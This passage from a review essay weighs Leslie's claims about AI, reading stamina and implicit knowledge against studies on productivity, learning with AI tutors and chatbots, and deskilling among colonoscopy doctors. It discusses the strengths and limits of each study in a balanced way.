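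Leslie thinks AI will complement skilled readers instead of replacing them. He predicts that the most productive users will be those who already have specialised knowledge and cognitive skills, since "It's all about the prompt". The show notes to *How To Get The Most Out of LLMs*, a podcast he recorded with the technology journalist Jasmine Sun, likewise mention that people vary widely in how much they get out of these tools.

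Studies disagree about whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained most, while the best became only a little faster and the quality of their work slipped slightly. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya who were given an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

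The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A support agent deals with problems that colleagues have solved many times, so a good suggested reply lets a beginner perform like a veteran. A business owner must decide what to ask and which advice suits the business, and an owner with bad judgement can make a costly mistake by following reasonable advice. If so, Leslie's prediction would hold for open-ended work but not for routine work. But both studies used AI much weaker than the systems of 2026, and neither measured how much people read or how long they could concentrate.

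### Judgement and implicit knowledge

In *Nine Principles For Success In The Age of AI*, Leslie (2025) assumes that intelligence, narrowly defined, will become cheap as AI improves. He guesses that other things will become relatively more valuable, including judgement, a sense of purpose, physical presence, love, self-expression and deep knowledge of a field. He advises readers to be "difficult to model", so that a machine would struggle to predict what they will say or how they will do their job. He offers these ideas as conjecture and says he has no expertise in AI or economics.

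Two months later, Leslie (2025) gave a fuller reason in *5 Reasons There Won't Be an AI Jobs Apocalypse*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance within five years. Leslie still consults occasionally in advertising, his old trade, and when he says something in a meeting that seems banal to him, others often treat it as an insight. He concludes that years of work left him with *implicit knowledge*, know-how that people use without being able to put it into words. Companies can write down explicit knowledge and train an AI on it, but he doesn't see where the AI would pick up the implicit kind. He thinks implicit knowledge also lets an experienced person notice that the client is asking the wrong question. He allows that an AI may manage this one day, but for now he takes it to be the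 difference between judgement and intelligence.

The customer-support study complicates this argument. Its AI tool learned from records of past conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that it spread the best agents' habits to newer ones. The best agents didn't have to explain those habits, because they were visible in what the agents typed. Implicit knowledge is safer from AI where it leaves no such record, as in a meeting about a client's real problem.

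Hiring at Anthropic gives Leslie some support. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. This supports one item on Leslie's list but counts against another, since he expected specialised knowledge to gain value too. Junior technical positions also make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before. Leslie says people acquire implicit knowledge by hanging around experienced colleagues and making mistakes, so if other employers do the same, fewer people will get the chance to learn this way. Anthropic is an unusual company with a stake in AI, but it may show early what heavy use of AI does to office work.

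Employees there also have more to read than they can manage. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce. They have built tools to monitor the agents so that they have less to read, which may reduce the advantage of having the stamina for long documents.

Leslie's two lines of argument fit together less neatly than he suggests. In *The Stamina Gap* he says that sustained thinking develops judgement and taste, so deep reading would help build the abilities he expects to last. But the implicit knowledge he describes in the jobs essay is "only truly gained from acting in and on the world", which is a better argument for getting a first job than for reading a long novel.

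### Did people give up first?

Leslie also writes in *The Stamina Gap* that whenever people claim AI has surpassed humans at thinking, it is worth asking "whether that's because we gave up on it first". He is referring to universities that have stopped expecting students to read whole books.

A machine can overtake people because it improves or because they get worse. Human decline could matter when AI is compared with people today, so an AI essay might be better than a student's partly because the student has read so little. But decline can't explain AI's success against a fixed standard. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Earlier generations of mathematicians, who grew up without smartphones, had tried and failed to solve them, so no recent loss of concentration can account for the result. Decline can't account for AI's progress in ordinary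 abilities either, since the recent falls in adult literacy are small compared with that progress over the same years.

Leslie's more recent writing on AI moves away from atrophy. *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men* (Leslie, November 2026) is mostly about whether anyone should trust Amodei and Anthropic with so much power. Leslie again distinguishes intelligence from judgement, this time in people. He calls Elon Musk highly intelligent but says Musk's brain is "optimised for profitable action, not accuracy".

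## What studies show about AI use and human skill

Researchers have directly tested how AI affects its users, though Leslie doesn't cite their work in *The Stamina Gap*. They have looked for reduced effort during a task, failure to acquire a skill, and deskilling, which is the loss of a skill someone already has. Leslie's "atrophy" refers to deskilling, the effect with the least evidence.

### Less effort

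Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, asked 54 people to write essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). For three sessions, one group of 18 used an LLM, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, was weakest in the LLM users and strongest in those without tools. The LLM users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

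Unsurprisingly, people do less work when a chatbot helps write the essay. The paper's subtitle refers to something more worrying, an "accumulation of cognitive debt", which suggests that saving effort now causes problems later. The evidence for this comes from a fourth session with only 18 people, in which former LLM users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used the LLM. The former LLM users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. But everybody switched, so there was no group that carried on as before. The former LLM users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, so the reduced connectivity could reflect a lack of practice rather than a loss of ability.

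Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), commenting on Kosmyna's paper, calculate that its design needed about 159 participants. They also find that the paper describes its statistical methods too poorly to check and reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in different places. Weaker connectivity might reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used no tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more delegation always means more cognitive debt. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

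There is better evidence that people stop thinking when they are offered an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, they gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

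In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and only 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they accepted four in five of its wrong answers. They were also more confident than people working alone. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told people after each puzzle how they had done, but the pattern remained.

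This supports the first part of Leslie's mechanism, since many people skipped the mental exercise when they could. It is also consistent with the Anthropic experiment in which analysts followed a biased agent's preferences. But real chatbots are wrong about such puzzles much less than half the time, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. They studied how people reason with AI and didn't test whether using it made people worse at reasoning later.

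### Learning with AI

The trials of learning give some support to Leslie's exception for serious study, because their results depend heavily on how much of the work the AI does.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, which differed in what pupils could use during practice. The first group had only their textbooks and notes. The second had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, based on GPT-4. The third had a tutor based on the same model, but with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

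Pupils with textbooks got 28% on the practice problems, compared with about 42% for those with the ordinary chatbot and 65% for those with the tutor. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group did about the same as the textbook group. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's answers were right only 51% of the time, but the researchers think the main problem was that pupils used it as a crutch. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but pupils would probably be more tempted to rely on it. The pupils didn't notice any harm, and those with the tutor wrongly believed it had raised their exam scores.

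The tutor therefore supports Leslie's concession less than it first appears to. It more than doubled practice scores but made no difference to exam scores, so it avoided the harm without building extra ability.

The programming trial that Anthropic described in its article on coding skills had a similar result. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to do two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 between those averages. AI users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes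 writing questions.

The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so experienced people can also fail to acquire a new skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the chatbot. Those who left the coding or debugging to it did badly in the quiz, while those who asked for explanations did about as well as people without AI, or better. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found much the same with fractions. In their second experiment, 585 American adults solved 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Of those who had the AI, 61% said they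 used it mainly to get answers.

| Average score on a test without AI | Never had AI | AI did the work | AI gave hints or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, maths exam | 32% | 27% (ordinary chatbot) | 32% (tutor) |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 67% | 24% to 39% | 65% to 86% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 77% | 65% | 76% |

Only the Turkish trial assigned the type of help at random. In the other studies people chose for themselves, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. This is less of a worry in the fractions study, because the groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand. It is a serious worry with the programmers, whom Shen and Tamkin split into groups of two to seven, with the 86% being the average for a group of two.

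AI has also improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI and barred the rest from using it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI.

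The students with AI had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, which is nearly the opposite of what Leslie fears. His rule about drafting fits the results fairly well, since students who had used AI mainly to write for them lost the improvement in their essays once they lost access. Gains also tended to be larger among students with better grades, which fits his prediction that skilled people get the most out of AI. The trial was short, and each test had only five questions.

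A 2026 review, *Is AI making us stupid?* by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people who researched a topic with AI learned less than people who used Google, and gave shorter and less helpful advice about it. The experimenters attributed this to AI finding and summarising sources for the participants. In the undergraduate trial, by contrast, everyone had an introductory text to read, and AI users most often asked for explanations of concepts. AI may therefore help people who use it alongside their reading and hurt those who use it as a replacement, much as with Leslie's summaries of the *Iliad*.

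Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the rosters of two elite student competitions. This resembles Leslie's distinction between the median user and the serious student. The finding is only a correlation, and some people may have turned to AI because they had already lost interest in improving.

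### Losing a skill

The main evidence that AI erodes existing skills comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It followed experienced doctors before and after they were given software that highlights suspicious growths. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they had the software for only some patients. When they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of about a fifth. If the software caused the fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

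The study is observational. It compares two periods, and the researchers didn't randomly assign some doctors to carry on without AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors doing nearly twice as many procedures may have been more tired or had less time for each. Randomly choosing which patients got the software doesn't remove this problem, because the schedule was busier for all of them.

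Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A doctor who has come to expect a highlighted box on the screen might look less carefully when the software is off. That would be no better for the patient, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* reports that the best performers declined the most, and treats this as a special danger of AI. Some of that decline would happen anyway, because luck helps people reach the top of any ranking and doesn't usually last. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

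A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and in 27.2% after they lost it, a difference well within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but some of those who found the fewest polyps did few procedures in that last phase. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the final rate was about the same as at the start, so the less experienced doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the software.

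The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish one. Like the Polish one, it lacked a group that never used AI, and its margin of error includes a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which are easier to miss. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is real, the two studies provide little evidence about the kind of atrophy Leslie describes, because spotting a growth on a screen is very different from following an argument through a book.

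### Calculators and satnavs

People have handed mental work to machines before, leaving arithmetic to calculators and much of route-finding to satellite navigation. Many people are now worse at both, or never learned them properly, but no general decline in thinking obviously followed. This raises the question of why AI should be any different.

One reply is that AI covers far more kinds of thinking than a calculator. Someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do and what the answer means, whereas an LLM can choose the sum, do it and explain the result. Shaw and Nave similarly distinguish offloading, in which people give a tool a particular task and keep control of the reasoning, from surrender, in which they give up the judgement too. The calculator also left people with plenty of other hard things to do. If mazes build stamina as well as maths does, people can give up any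 one hard task and still build stamina through others, but not if they give up most of them. These differences make AI more dangerous than a calculator in principle, but they don't show that it has done more damage.

Cash and colleagues give a reason to expect the damage to be limited. They separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which people use in almost everything they do. They think using AI in place of practicing a skill will "almost certainly" interfere with learning it, and may cause people to lose it. Basic abilities may be safer because the poor record of far transfer suggests that even years of effort barely improve them, so a lack of effort may not weaken them much either.

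That inference isn't conclusive. Someone who eats enough fruit gains little from extra vitamin C, but would still get scurvy without any. Ordinary life might likewise give most adults all the mental exercise they can benefit from, in which case extra exercise wouldn't help them but getting much less would still harm them. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to produce modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar impact.

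The argument by Cash and colleagues raises another problem for Leslie. Stamina, as he describes it, is much closer to a basic ability than to a skill like long division. If basic abilities resist change, AI won't take much stamina away, but reading long novels won't build much either. Leslie's best evidence that practice does build stamina is the Lucknow trial, which is an exception to the research Cash and colleagues rely on. His argument needs that exception to hold for adults.

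### Has anyone measured endurance?

None of these studies measures endurance in AI users over months or years. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they counted how often people gave up. In their first experiment, people who had just lost access to GPT-5 skipped 20% of the remaining fraction problems, compared with 11% for people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened participants with a test taken beforehand, and the difference shrank to 10% against 7%, which was not statistically significant. People who had used the AI mainly for answers skipped 13%, though they had chosen to use it that way. Liu and colleagues report that the general pattern also held in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

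Giving up isn't quite the same as tiring, and three fraction problems are over too quickly to show much fatigue, whereas the Lucknow tests lasted up to half an hour. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have seen no point in doing by hand what a computer had been doing for them a minute earlier. The whole session took about 15 minutes, so the reluctance might have gone by the next morning.

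Studies that cover longer periods measure learning rather than the ability to concentrate. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. This is worrying evidence that students are failing to learn. It also suggests that they are getting less practice at concentrating, but it doesn't show whether they can still concentrate when they have to.

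*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better data are scarce. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show what they get done with the skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but on a much smaller scale. Researchers could help fill this gap for stamina with the Lucknow method, by giving students the same kind of long test and seeing after a year whether those with AI tired sooner than those without. Keeping a group away from AI for that long would be hard. In an early pilot of the programming trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did when Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings.
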